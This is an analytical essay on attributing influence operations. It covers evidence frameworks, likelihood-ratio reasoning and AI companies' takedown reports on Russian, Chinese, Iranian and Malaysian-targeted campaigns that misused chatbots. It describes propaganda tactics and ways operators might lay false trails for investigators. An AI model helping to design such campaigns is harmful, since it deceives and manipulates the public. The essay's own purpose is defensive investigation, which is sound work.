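*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022), written for two expert centres, NATO's on strategic communications and a European one on hybrid threats known as Hybrid CoE, sorts evidence into three types. Technical evidence consists of the digital traces that operators leave behind. Behavioural evidence concerns how the accounts act, and contextual evidence concerns what they post, the political setting and who benefits. Each type can come from open sources, proprietary company data or classified intelligence. Investigators also make a legal and ethical assessment of whether to name anyone. The framework arranges these four categories and three kinds of source in a grid of 12 cells.

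| | Open sources | Proprietary sources | Classified sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Domain ownership, network addresses, economic ties | Data from the company's own systems | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting times, sharing, links between accounts | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus intercepts and informants |
| Contextual | Content, language, politics, who benefits | The same, plus earlier takedowns with suspected links | The same, plus secret political assessments |
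| Legal and ethical | Libel, research ethics, danger to the researcher | Political and commercial interests, data protection | Strategy towards the country concerned, political interests, data protection |

The framework borrows from cybersecurity, but Pamment and Smith argue that influence operations are a different problem. Forensic evidence can usually show whether a hacker broke into a network, whereas a propagandist joins a public argument in which it is hard to tell who started a story and who repeated it. In 2018, for instance, hundreds of real people had signed up to attend a demonstration before Facebook removed the group that a hostile actor had created to promote it.

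Technical evidence usually gives the strongest link to an operator, but outsiders rarely have enough of it. One academic study of trolls on news sites relied only on network addresses, which a VPN can falsify, to locate users. Companies see much more, including how someone created an account and what else that person did on the service. Intelligence agencies may see even more, but they seldom publish it because that could expose their sources.

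Contextual evidence is much easier to get. When Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations from 2017 to 2020, they found that 95% analysed the political background or the narratives in the content. They consider contextual evidence the hardest kind to study, because interpretation is subjective and an operator can design a campaign to look like someone else's.

The legal and ethical assessment affects what the public reads, though it adds no evidence about who was responsible. A company may choose vaguer words because it fears a lawsuit or wants to keep its access to a market. In 2020 the European Union's diplomatic service reportedly softened a report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. Readers cannot tell whether a phrase such as "individuals associated with" reflects weak evidence or legal caution.

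One scenario in the framework shows how the cells combine. A researcher joins a closed social media group that mixes vaccine disinformation with genuine health advice. Several accounts lead to a web domain owned by a public relations company, whose website mentions a relevant contract. Pamment and Smith give the technical evidence high confidence, and the behavioural and contextual evidence medium confidence. Those ratings are reasonable for the link to the company, but the contract is only weak evidence of who the client was, since the company may have signed it for something else.

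Companies often get no further than this. Pamment and Smith also examined Disinfodex, a database that then listed 520 takedowns by the major platforms, about two-thirds of which had a clear attribution. Public relations, marketing and communications firms accounted for 21% of the attributed cases, the largest category, while governments accounted for 7%. Most of those firms probably had clients, but investigators cannot identify them from a platform's own data and need outside evidence such as financial records or private messages.

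The framework predates takedown reports by AI companies. An AI company's proprietary data includes prompts, which do not fit neatly into any one row. Operators sometimes name their employers in prompts, and a prompt that names a client is closer to a private message than to a server log. An AI company may therefore be able to take attribution further than a social media platform can, provided the operator wrote the truth.

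### Testing the framework on Russian operations

Smith and colleagues, working with Ukraine's Centre for Strategic Communications, applied the framework to Russian operations aimed at Ukraine and its neighbours. They had mostly open sources, and their cases show how much the value of a technical trace varies.

One case concerned the website of a foundation set up by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Wagner. The site used a Russian registrar, hid its owner's name, shared a server address with about 1,700 other sites and renewed a free security certificate every 90 days. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that none of these facts proves anything alone, but argue that together they increase confidence. The increase should be small, because plenty of harmless Russian websites would have all four features. The foundation's known connection to Prigozhin is far better evidence.

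The traces in another case were much more distinctive. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for substitute websites. They linked a site to RT only if it matched on at least two technical indicators, such as server address and Google Analytics code. Some sites also used RT's own name servers, the machines that direct visitors to a web address. Few unrelated sites would share these features.

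The longest case concerned claims about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages on the subject from July to December 2023 and identified 86 "information incidents", each with at least six messages on a shared theme. In a sample of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same content within one to three minutes. Elsewhere, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments on the pages of Ukrainian news outlets, with wording that matched templates from a Telegram channel called "Digital Army of Russia".

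Smith and colleagues adapted Jason Healey's ten-step scale for cyberattacks to describe the Russian state's role. The scale runs from states that prohibit attacks to states that carry them out with their own staff. The middle steps matter most for influence operations. In a "state-encouraged" operation, outsiders are in control and the government encourages them as a matter of policy. In a "state-shaped" operation, the government also gives some support, such as informal coordination. In a "state-coordinated" operation, the government organises the outsiders and gives them technical or tactical advice. In a "state-ordered" operation, it uses them to act on its behalf.

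The investigators concluded with high confidence, which they defined as at least 80%, that the corruption campaign was somewhere between state-shaped and state-coordinated. They had no payment records, contracts or internal instructions, and they acknowledged that some people spreading the material may have had no connection to the state.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is less independent than it looks. Smith and colleagues say they are confident because several independent kinds of evidence agree. However, the analysts had selected the incidents partly because the messages matched Kremlin narratives and came from channels known to spread them. They were therefore bound to find the match with Russian state messaging that Smith and colleagues count as contextual evidence.

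All the cases also involved operations that the researchers already considered Russian or pro-Kremlin. They did not try the framework on a campaign found to be run by a private firm or unpaid enthusiasts, so the test cannot show how often investigators using it would wrongly blame a state. It does show that investigators can use the framework to set out their reasoning and gaps. Smith and colleagues recommend independent indicators from at least two of the three kinds of evidence before anyone makes a high-confidence attribution.

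### What confidence words mean

The same word can stand for different probabilities. Smith and colleagues compare several scales by converting them to scores out of 100. A score of 70 is "likely" on one scale, "medium" on another and "high confidence" on two more. Their verdict on the corruption campaign, "high (≥80%)", would be "very high" on those last two scales. The British government's scale uses "unlikely" for 25–35% and "highly likely" for 80–90%. OpenAI's "very likely" for the Russian origin of the Burke Institute accounts presumably means something close to "highly likely" on the British scale, but a reader can't be sure without a definition.

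Many intelligence analysts separate likelihood, the chance that a claim is true, from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence for it. Takedown reports often merge the two. An analyst might judge it "likely, with low confidence" that a state directed an operation, because the few available facts point that way but one new document could overturn the judgment.

Many reports give no confidence level. Of the 59 that Pamment and Smith reviewed, eight expressed high confidence in an attribution, two medium and none low. The others either made no attribution or presented it as fact, sometimes while acknowledging that the researchers could not verify it. A single level for a whole case can also mislead. In the ferry port case, "high confidence" might be right for the agency but far too strong for its client. Anthropic's "high confidence" in the Russian state media case covers the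 claim that the users passed their text to those outlets, but not who, if anyone, instructed them.

### Rival explanations

A government can benefit from a campaign it had nothing to do with. Before blaming a government, investigators should ask whether the evidence would be about as likely if someone else were responsible.

Firms for hire often produce material for clients with conflicting aims. Anthropic found that LKM, the French agency with about 70 fake news sites, rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. The Kenyan operator used the same template for politicians and retail brands. These habits point to a commercial operator, but they don't rule out a state client, because governments hire such firms too.

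Sympathisers believe in the cause and act without orders. They can repeat a government's public positions but should not know its unpublished ones. If the ferry port comments had attacked a clause in the sale contract a week before the neighbouring government raised it in public, a sympathiser would be a poor explanation. But if the comments always came a day after the minister's speeches, a sympathiser would explain them almost as well as a government contract would.

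Copycats reuse someone else's text or methods. For example, the "Digital Army of Russia" channel distributed templates for other people to paste. Nineteen matching comments show that the commenters used the templates, but some may have been volunteers whom no official had contacted.

An operator may also lay a false trail. A Russian file name or a few spelling mistakes are very easy to plant, so they are weak evidence. Months of log-ins that follow another country's working week and public holidays are much harder to fake. Traces that the operator did not know about, such as a company's internal records, are stronger evidence still. But false trails still take some effort and can fail, so investigators should have positive evidence of one before preferring it to a simpler explanation.

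### How much three clues are worth

The odds calculation used earlier to detect accounts also works for attribution. A clue's likelihood ratio is the number by which it multiplies the odds.

Suppose the investigator has established that the agency ran the ferry port accounts and now wants to know whether the neighbouring government directed it. Past cases suggest that about one such agency in ten worked under state direction, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. The investigator then finds three clues: the comments repeat the government's arguments, increase after ministers' speeches, and use the same unusual phrases as the state broadcaster. Each clue is ten times as likely if the government directed the campaign as if it did not, so its likelihood ratio is 10.

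If the clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 1,000, to about 111 to 1. But all three might arise because the agency's writers copy their material every morning from the website of the state broadcaster, which repeats the government's arguments, covers the speeches and supplies the phrases. Once the investigator knows about the copying, the three clues together are no stronger evidence than one.

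| How the clues are related | The odds are multiplied by | Final odds | Probability of state direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 | 111 to 1 | 99% |
| Overlapping, so the second adds a factor of 2 and the third 1.5 | 10 × 2 × 1.5 = 30 | 3.3 to 1 | 77% |
| All three reflect one fact | 10 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |

The same three clues can therefore make a conclusion nearly certain or only slightly more likely than not, depending on whether they are independent. The starting odds also matter. If only one agency in 100 worked under state direction, three independent clues would give a 91% probability of state direction, while three clues that all reflected a single fact would give 9%. Investigators rarely know these numbers, but they can still ask whether one ordinary cause would have produced several of their clues.

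Analysts should also check which explanations each likelihood ratio compares. The government's arguments may be ten times as likely to appear in a state campaign as in one for a randomly chosen private client. But they are hardly more likely to appear in a state campaign than in one for a rival bidder who wants to flatter that government, so the ratio for that comparison is close to 1.

### The 2025 influence-as-a-service case

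Anthropic faced this problem in its first influence case, a network that worked for paying clients and whose messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns. It did not confirm a state link, which was the right decision on the published evidence. The resemblance is only one clue, since a business with interests in a country may want the same messages as that country's government. With the starting odds and likelihood ratio from the ferry port example, the probability of a state link would be 53%. The network also had several clients, and each needs separate evidence, because proof that one was a government would not show that the others were.

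A government may hire a firm so that its own role is hard to prove. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that commercial operators give clients plausible deniability and sell them capabilities they could not build themselves. Finding no link to a state is therefore only weak evidence that no state was involved.

### Sophistication as a clue

Investigators have often treated technical skill as a sign of state involvement, because governments could afford large teams and specialised tools. Anthropic argued in September 2026 that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". Its evidence came from hacking cases in which a political activist with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator had each used AI agents to attack many victims. A year earlier, such work would have needed a skilled team.

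AI has made a campaign's sophistication weaker evidence that a state is behind it. Suppose that 60% of state hacking groups could once run a sophisticated campaign, compared with 5% of other groups. Seeing one would have multiplied the odds that a state was responsible by 12. If AI raises the share of other groups to 50%, seeing one multiplies those odds by only 1.2.

The argument probably applies to influence operations too, although Anthropic did not apply it to them. Fluent text in 20 languages once implied a staff of translators, but LKM used Claude to publish in about 20. One person in Bangladesh automated the writing of at least 300 false stories. Anthropic also found Iranian users generating plans and manuals that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. These users were in fact working within or on behalf of state institutions, but the manuals alone would no longer be good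 evidence of that.

Smith and colleagues suggest that signs of significant resources, such as advertising or paid staff, may support a finding that a state coordinated an operation. AI weakens this part of the framework by making some resources cheap, so investigators now need to ask which ones. AI can write the posts and the staff handbook, but someone still has to pay for advertising, radio airtime and human employees. Spending on these remains a useful clue, though a rich private client could cover it too.

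Anthropic suggests that intent now distinguishes states from other hackers better than sophistication does. This is not much help with influence operations, where investigators have to infer intent largely from the content and who benefits. A hired firm, a sympathiser and a government may all want the same election result.

### The Malaysian case

Anthropic's GTG-84005 case shows how much an attribution can establish without identifying the client. Anthropic removed the account of a user who had built a platform for manipulating elections, aimed mainly at Malaysia. The platform combined census data with millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies on the issues of race, religion and royalty. It also ran about 1,000 fake X accounts and a fake news site called "Malaysia Pulse". The user produced dossiers of invented allegations against an opposition politician and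 civil society groups.

Anthropic reports "clear links" to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, and says the company sold access to the platform. Its account of the case does not explain what the links were or give a confidence level, but Anthropic published indicators that other investigators can examine, including domains, hosting addresses and code repositories.

Malaysiakini's *Istanbul tech firm rejects claims it abused Claude AI* (2026) reports that the company denied any involvement, knowledge or approval. The company was reviewing whether someone, possibly a person formerly associated with it, had used its name or digital assets without its knowledge. It planned to file a criminal complaint once it had concrete findings. A guilty company might issue the same denial, so the denial is weak evidence of innocence, but the alternative explanation is specific enough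 to test. Such a person could still have access to the company's domains or code, so finding those in the operation would not prove that the company was involved. Customers' payments into the company's bank account would be much stronger evidence.

Even if Anthropic is right about the company, no client has been established. The clearest clue is a request for a million artificial views on the account of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. Together with the dossier against an opposition politician, the request suggests that some of the work was meant to help the government. It does not show that the prime minister asked for the views or knew about them. The prime minister's office could have ordered the work, a supporter could have done so alone, or the company might have been preparing a demonstration for potential customers.

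Some evidence supports the idea of a demonstration. Anthropic found that the user had pursued a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, so the operator was still looking for customers. Anthropic found no evidence that the attempt succeeded. CNA's *AI firm Anthropic says it disrupted election manipulation operation targeting voters* (2026) went slightly further, reporting that the user had "unsuccessfully pursued" the contract. Anthropic's wording leaves open the possibility of a deal it could not see, but the approach is not evidence that the regulator wanted one. Utusan Malaysia's *MCMC nafi manipulasi sentimen politik* (2026) reported that the MCMC denied any part in such activity. In the statement quoted in Haizan's *Laporan Anthropic* (2026), the MCMC added that the work described was outside its mandate.

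A foreign sponsor is also possible. "Malaysia Pulse" republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets and removed signs of their origin. That would suit either government, but the site also rewrote ordinary Malaysian news, and the operator may have used whatever free material would fill the site. ABC Color's *Malasia pide explicaciones a Anthropic por presunta operación para manipular a votantes* (2026) describes an alleged foreign operation. If Anthropic is right, the operator was foreign, but the client may still have been Malaysian.

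The MCMC is now investigating an operation whose developer had tried to sell to it. *No progress in AI political influence probe as MCMC awaits Anthropic response* (Morden, 2026) reported that the investigation had made no further progress by 23 November 2026. The deputy communications minister told parliament that the regulator was still waiting for Anthropic to reply, repeating her answer of 11 November. Anthropic can supply the user's conversations and account details, which might name a customer. Proof of payment is more likely to be in bank records and contracts, which Turkish and Malaysian authorities are better placed to obtain.

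## Operators' own prompts and work reports as evidence

The conversations that the Malaysian regulator is waiting for are a kind of evidence that investigators used to get only from leaks, defectors and intercepted messages. Some operators ask a chatbot to help them draft plans, report to managers, set pay and pitch to clients, and in doing so they describe their operation to the company that provides the model. OpenAI, for example, reported in June 2026 that a group of accounts had used ChatGPT to write and polish work reports, which revealed the group's thinking about operational security.

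The AI company's logs prove what somebody submitted and when, but not that it is true. Suppose the leader of the ferry port team asks a chatbot to improve a weekly report to the client. According to the draft, the team posted 400 comments under 60 names, the agency hired two more writers, and the ports minister postponed the sale because of the campaign. Investigators can search for the comments, and two new accounts on the AI service would support the claim about hiring. But neither the team leader nor the AI company is likely to know why the minister postponed the sale.

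A document's reliability depends partly on its purpose. Sales material describes what the seller hopes to be paid for. The operator of the Malaysian platform marketed it as "military-grade", and one of its dashboards recorded engagement in the millions for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify that figure. In the "Fish Food" case, the user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what looked like an election interference team in Africa. The most ambitious project the user discussed had an annual budget of up to $600,000, but OpenAI could not find any activity in Africa that matched the sales pitches. A plan shows only what its author intended. A status report covers past events, but its author is writing for someone who will judge them by it. Pay tables are usually more reliable because the staff would soon notice a mistake.

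### China's "cyber special operations"

In February 2026 OpenAI described a ChatGPT account that it linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The user mostly asked the model to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", meaning covert influence work against the Chinese Communist Party's critics at home and abroad.

In mid-October 2025 the user asked for something more. Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister, had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, and the user wanted help with a plan to discredit her. It had six parts:

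- posting and amplifying negative comments about her
- attacking her position on immigration, partly through emails to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents
- stirring up complaints about the cost of living
- accusing her of far-right leanings
- directing anger at American tariffs
- spreading positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia

The model refused to help. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign and asked the model to polish it. The operation had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The report covered the first five themes but not Inner Mongolia. It also included a claim that the team had asked Japanese influencers for support.

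It also listed hashtags, including one that meant "right-wing symbiont" in slightly unnatural Japanese. OpenAI found small numbers of posts with that hashtag on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, next to memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections and the effect of American tariffs on Japanese farming. Many of the accounts were also created in late October. In November a more idiomatic version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes, and one YouTube channel used both versions for the same video.

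This match is strong evidence that the user had inside knowledge. The user set out the themes in mid-October, before most of the accounts existed. A bystander could have copied the hashtag later, but only by finding posts that almost nobody saw, since none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. The match doesn't show how senior the user was or who ordered the campaign.

The user's other reports described a much larger effort. According to one, 300 operators in the user's province were working on influence operations, and others mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The reports listed more than 100 tactics and over 300 foreign platforms. They also described the teams' experiments with locally run models, including the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm the claim about the models.

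OpenAI found support for some of the individual stories, though the matches were not equally good:

- **A website about dissidents.** The user described a site that published personal information about more than 20 dissidents and called it a "pro-Japan exhibition hall". Those words appeared in the logo of revealscum[.]com, which OpenAI had linked in May 2024 to "Spamouflage", a long-running Chinese operation. The phrase is distinctive, but anyone could have read it on the site.
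- **A faked death.** The user claimed that operators had spread a false obituary and gravestone pictures of the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported exactly such a hoax in October 2023. That confirms the hoax, but it also means that people with no part in it could have known the details.
- **An attack on an X account.** The user described provoking a critic called Hui Bo into arguments, filing thousands of complaints about his replies and creating lookalike accounts. By 29 November 2025, X had restricted the real account and its search showed several imitations. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints, and X might have had another reason for the restriction.

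One X account linked the two campaigns independently of the user's claims. In January 2025 it posted nine replies attacking the dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders, both named by the user as targets. It was then inactive until 19 November, when it posted five tweets with the original Takaichi hashtag. This suggests that the same people ran both campaigns, although the account could have changed hands in between.

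Other claims left no public trace. The user wrote that operators had posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and quoted an official as saying that others had forged documents from a US county court. OpenAI said it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims". In 2023, US prosecutors accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents abroad, which makes the stories more plausible. But the charges were public, so a person inventing such stories could have borrowed from them.

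The evidence does not fully support OpenAI's description of an apparently large-scale programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The staffing figure comes from the user's own reports, and a small team could have produced the handful of posts that OpenAI found. The user's less flattering figures are easier to believe. The user reported that fewer than 150 of the unit's more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms (under 0.3%) received over 300 shares or comments, which someone boasting would be unlikely to include. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the Takaichi campaign's accounts in the first few days, but this admission is less reliable because it gives an excuse for poor results.

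### Three Iranian institutions

In the case Anthropic labels GTG-34001, the operators told the chatbot where they worked. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so they had used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register. But they repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation. Anthropic removed three accounts and linked each to a different body:

- the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization (ICCO), which is part of Iran's culture ministry
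- the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi, a province in the north-east, which ran a "cognitive warfare" command room from a seminary in Mashhad
- the Bina Cultural Observatory, part of the Islamic Propaganda Organization

The work was consistent with the institutions' roles. The ICCO user had Claude prepare documents for a ministry, including a nine-part programme for influencing foreign audiences and plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. The user wrote that the cultural attachés' role was "not to be the narrator, but the director". The Mashhad operation turned public reports by Iran's security services into posts by invented personas with no visible link to those services. The Bina user wrote messages in the voice of a spokesperson for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's most powerful military force, and attributed false claims to American research institutions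 such as RAND and Brookings.

Besides what the users called themselves, Anthropic relied on the institutions' branding in document footers and on public sources that confirmed the roles of the people who led the Mashhad command room. For Bina, Anthropic linked the operation to a director-level official through public sources and account telemetry, the technical data an account generates when someone uses it.

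Some of this evidence is more independent than the rest. The branding came through the same accounts as the users' descriptions of themselves, and anyone can copy a footer. Public sources can confirm that a commander holds a certain post, but not that he or she typed the prompts. In the Bina case, for example, a user who could write as an IRGC spokesperson could also write as a director. Telemetry is better evidence because the user has less control over it, though Anthropic did not specify in its key findings what the telemetry showed.

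Even so, the overall identification is convincing. The users tried to hide their location from Anthropic but revealed who they were while doing long, dull administrative work. Somebody who wanted to frame an Iranian institution would have had to produce manuals, project codes and ministry plans that no outsider was likely to read. Anthropic says each user worked "within or on behalf of" an institution, which sensibly leaves open whether they were employees or contractors.

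The scale of the Mashhad operation is less certain. Anthropic reports that the operation used dozens of activists and paid for promotion on more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic observed some of the content in circulation, but its key findings do not show whether it counted the channels itself or took the number from the operators' documents.

### Dark Clark

OpenAI published its "Dark Clark" case on 8 October 2026. The operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and connected through VPNs. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content. Much of what the company knows about the campaigns therefore comes from the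 operators' own descriptions.

The front organisation was the Social Research Center, the Latin American body whose local staff apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. Antoniuk reported that it presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Its supposed leader, "Mia Clark", was invented. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles published through the centre, many of them original research.

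Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports that the Russian operators discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire. OpenAI concluded from this that they probably controlled the centre and were not just employees or observers. This conclusion is sensible because ordinary employees rarely decide one another's pay. However, an outside bookkeeper or personnel adviser might have the same conversations, so evidence that the decisions took effect would strengthen the case. For instance, if the operators discussed dismissing a researcher, investigators could check whether that person's name then disappeared from the centre's website.

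Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. In one recording, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off the water supply to La Paz, which the government denied. In another, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. When a script in OpenAI's logs predates a recording with the same words, OpenAI has evidence of authorship that does not depend on what the operators told their boss.

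The Peruvian story depends much more on the operators' word. They claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a Ukrainian nationalist movement that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that the Peruvian outlet Extra had reported one such event at a school. A Polish news report about the event then prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

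The event, the articles and the politician's reaction are therefore real. The connection between the email and the event is less certain, because operators who read about a Bandera event in the press could have claimed afterwards that they had arranged it.

This is a serious possibility because OpenAI caught the same operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. The company warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", though it placed the operation in the fifth of the Breakout Scale's six categories. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that "Russian underlings" had used AI as a shortcut to do less work. People trying to do less work would also have a motive to pad their reports.

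OpenAI found possible connections to Politology, the influence branch that investigators have also linked to the Central African case, but it named no Russian agency. The operators asked ChatGPT about Politology far more than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for work that others had linked to Politology, including anti-government graffiti in Buenos Aires and a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. Lautman reports that OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was responsible.

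Both clues are weak evidence that the operators belonged to Politology. People who worked there would have less need to ask a chatbot about it, although they might want to know what the press was writing. Rivals, former colleagues and imitators would be curious too. The claims of credit would be good evidence of membership if the operators were honest, but they had a record of claiming other people's work. Lautman also describes an investigation that found invoices showing Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Invoices are much better evidence than boasts, but the investigation did not establish whether these subscriptions had any connection to Dark Clark.

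Дубровский drops some of this caution in *"Темная Кларк" Кремля. Как ИИ помогает России влиять на Западное полушарие*, an article for the Russian-language broadcaster Radio Svoboda whose summary attributes the operation to "Russian special services." OpenAI had attributed the work to people in Russia, and the connection to intelligence services depends on an unproven link to Politology.

### Who established what

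| Case | What the operators asserted | What the company observed | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cyber special operations" | 300 operators in one province, more than 100 tactics, dissidents driven offline | A request for a plan, the model's refusal, a later status report, and posts with the same rare hashtag | The Jie Lijian hoax took place, and US prosecutors had alleged similar police tactics; neither confirms this user's role |
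| GTG-34001 | The users' institutions, locations and jobs | Branded documents, account telemetry, some of the content in circulation | Public sources confirmed the roles of some of the people involved, but not who was typing |
| Dark Clark | Control of the research centre, fake emails to schools, credit for stories about Milei | Russian prompts, talk of pay and hiring, scripts for fakes | A school event took place, the press covered it, and officials denied false stories; none of this identifies a sponsor |

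The last column has the least evidence in every case. Outsiders mostly confirmed that an event happened or that a person exists, but the evidence linking either to the account still comes from the company.

### How operators' words can mislead

The most obvious problem with operators' work reports is exaggeration, since a team that has failed still wants its budget renewed. Suppose that 90% of successful teams tell their managers that a campaign worked, and 60% of unsuccessful teams do the same. A report of success then multiplies the odds that the campaign worked by only 1.5. An AI model may add to the exaggeration, because when a user asks it to polish a weak report, it can make stronger claims than the user did. Investigators should therefore read the user's original draft as well as the model's version.

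The user may not have written the document. A journalist, translator, academic or police officer who asks a chatbot to translate a leaked Politology memo could leave much the same text in the logs as the official who wrote it. The conversation history usually helps to distinguish them. An author tends to return with new drafts, answer questions about missing details and ask for changes before a deadline, while a translator may want the whole text translated once.

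Role-play prompts can also look like real planning. A novelist might ask for secret police reports, or a student might be taking part in a war game. Either could have written a single prompt like the Takaichi plan, but the later status report and the matching posts make that very unlikely.

False trails may become easier to lay as companies publish more cases, because operators can learn from each report what investigators look for. An operator could paste a memo with a rival agency's letterhead into a chatbot for the company to find. A careful operator could also add one false detail, such as the wrong client name, to an otherwise genuine operation.

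Readers see only the passages that a company quotes or paraphrases, partly because of limits on exposing users' conversations. They cannot tell whether "we hired two people" followed a request for a short story, or how many of the user's other claims failed when investigators checked them.

The number of failures matters because a long list of boasts will produce some matches by chance. If a user invents 100 claims about harassing dissidents, and each has a one in 20 chance of resembling something online, about five will appear to be confirmed. OpenAI gives several examples in which the Chinese user's claims fitted public activity and acknowledges that many others did not, or could not, correspond to anything visible. It does not say how many claims it checked. The rare hashtag is persuasive even without that count, but lookalike accounts are so common on social media that they are much weaker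 evidence.

### Turning a boast into a finding

The best check is whether the user knew something about the operation before the public did, which an AI company can determine from the timestamps in its logs. A plan dated before the first post, or a script dated before the recording, rules out that the user only read about the operation afterwards. If the prompt came later, it needs to contain a detail so obscure that an outsider would probably never have seen it.

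Investigators can also look for records that the operator does not control. X's records would show whether thousands of complaints about Hui Bo arrived and which accounts sent them. Bank records would show who paid the researchers at the Social Research Center, and the researchers may have contracts and messages from "Mia Clark". A second company may find the same people in its log-in data.

Claims about effects need a further check, because an operator may take credit for a real event it did not cause. If the ports minister had announced the postponement before the team posted its first comment, the team leader's boast would be false. If the announcement came afterwards, investigators would still need to know whether the minister had seen the comments and whether the sale had other problems.

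Evidence from the schools in Lima could settle much of the Peruvian claim. If the schools kept the emails, investigators could check whether they arrived before the events, trace the server that sent them and compare their wording with the operators' prompts. A matching email would show that the operators had contacted the schools, and the head teachers could say whether they would have held the events without the email.

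## Rating how far an operation reached

The leader of the ferry port team told the client that the campaign had made the minister postpone the sale. Investigators need a way to judge reach that doesn't depend on operators' own claims of success, and OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale for this. Ben Nimmo introduced it in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020, before he joined OpenAI. It rates an operation by where its content travels, so an analyst can apply it within days of finding the first posts. Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020) presents the scale as a way to assess impact "without having to measure changes in behavior".

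### The six categories

| Category | Nimmo's test in 2020 | In the ferry port case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The content stays in one community on one platform | The comments circulate in a single Facebook group |
| 2 | It stays in one community on several platforms, or reaches several communities on one platform | The comments appear on Facebook and X, but only the team's own accounts respond |
| 3 | It reaches several communities on several social media platforms | Real residents' groups and a fishing club share the comments on both sites |
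| 4 | Mainstream media carry it beyond social media | A radio host reads one of the comments on air |
| 5 | A celebrity, political candidate or other high-profile person amplifies it | A candidate for president repeats it at a rally |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence | The minister postpones the sale because of it |

A community, in Nimmo's sense, is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. A partisan page with thousands of followers can stay in Category 1 because its followers already agree with it. A small operation can also jump several categories at once. Even if the ferry port comments had reached nobody beyond the team's own accounts, a mention by one radio host would still move the campaign from Category 2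 to Category 4.

Nimmo refined the definitions in an essay for *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators* (2022), a collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson. Category 4 now requires the media to report the operation's claims uncritically, though they need not endorse them. The *Los Angeles Times* did this in 2017 when it illustrated an article about a backlash against Starbucks with two tweets from Russian troll accounts. Under the 2020 wording, a bot that called for violence could have reached Category 6, the top of the scale, even if it had no readers. Category 6 now requires a real effect or a credible risk of one, and a risk is credible if the operators show both the intent and the apparent ability to cause the effect.

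The essay calls the result "potential impact". Nimmo reasons that an operation cannot succeed unless people see its content, and may fail even if they do. He wrote the tests and now leads investigations at OpenAI, where he oversees many of the best-known ratings. That should make OpenAI's ratings fairly consistent with one another, but it also means they get little independent scrutiny before publication.

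### More platforms, not always more people

The lowest ratings are usually easy to check. OpenAI placed the Iranian operation STORM-2035 in Category 1 because it was active on one platform and real users hardly picked up its content. Its tweets typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments.

In 2024 OpenAI had placed another Iranian network, IUVM, in Category 2. Besides a website, IUVM had accounts on TikTok, VKontakte and Odnoklassniki with 10, 76 and 274 followers. Both ratings fit the definitions, but IUVM got the higher one by posting in more places, which does not mean that more people saw its work.

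OpenAI sometimes adds finer grades that the original scale doesn't have. In early 2025, for example, it put an Iranian operation at the "low end" of Category 2 when the operation's X account followed 895 others but had only 157 followers. The wording is useful to readers, but Nimmo's published tests include no cutoff for the low end.

The Russian operation "Stop News" had a much larger audience than IUVM and ended up in the same category. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) gives these figures:

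- The main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets.
- A TikTok channel with an AI-generated newsreader had about 1,900 followers and 5,855 likes across 56 videos.
- A YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of 5,100.
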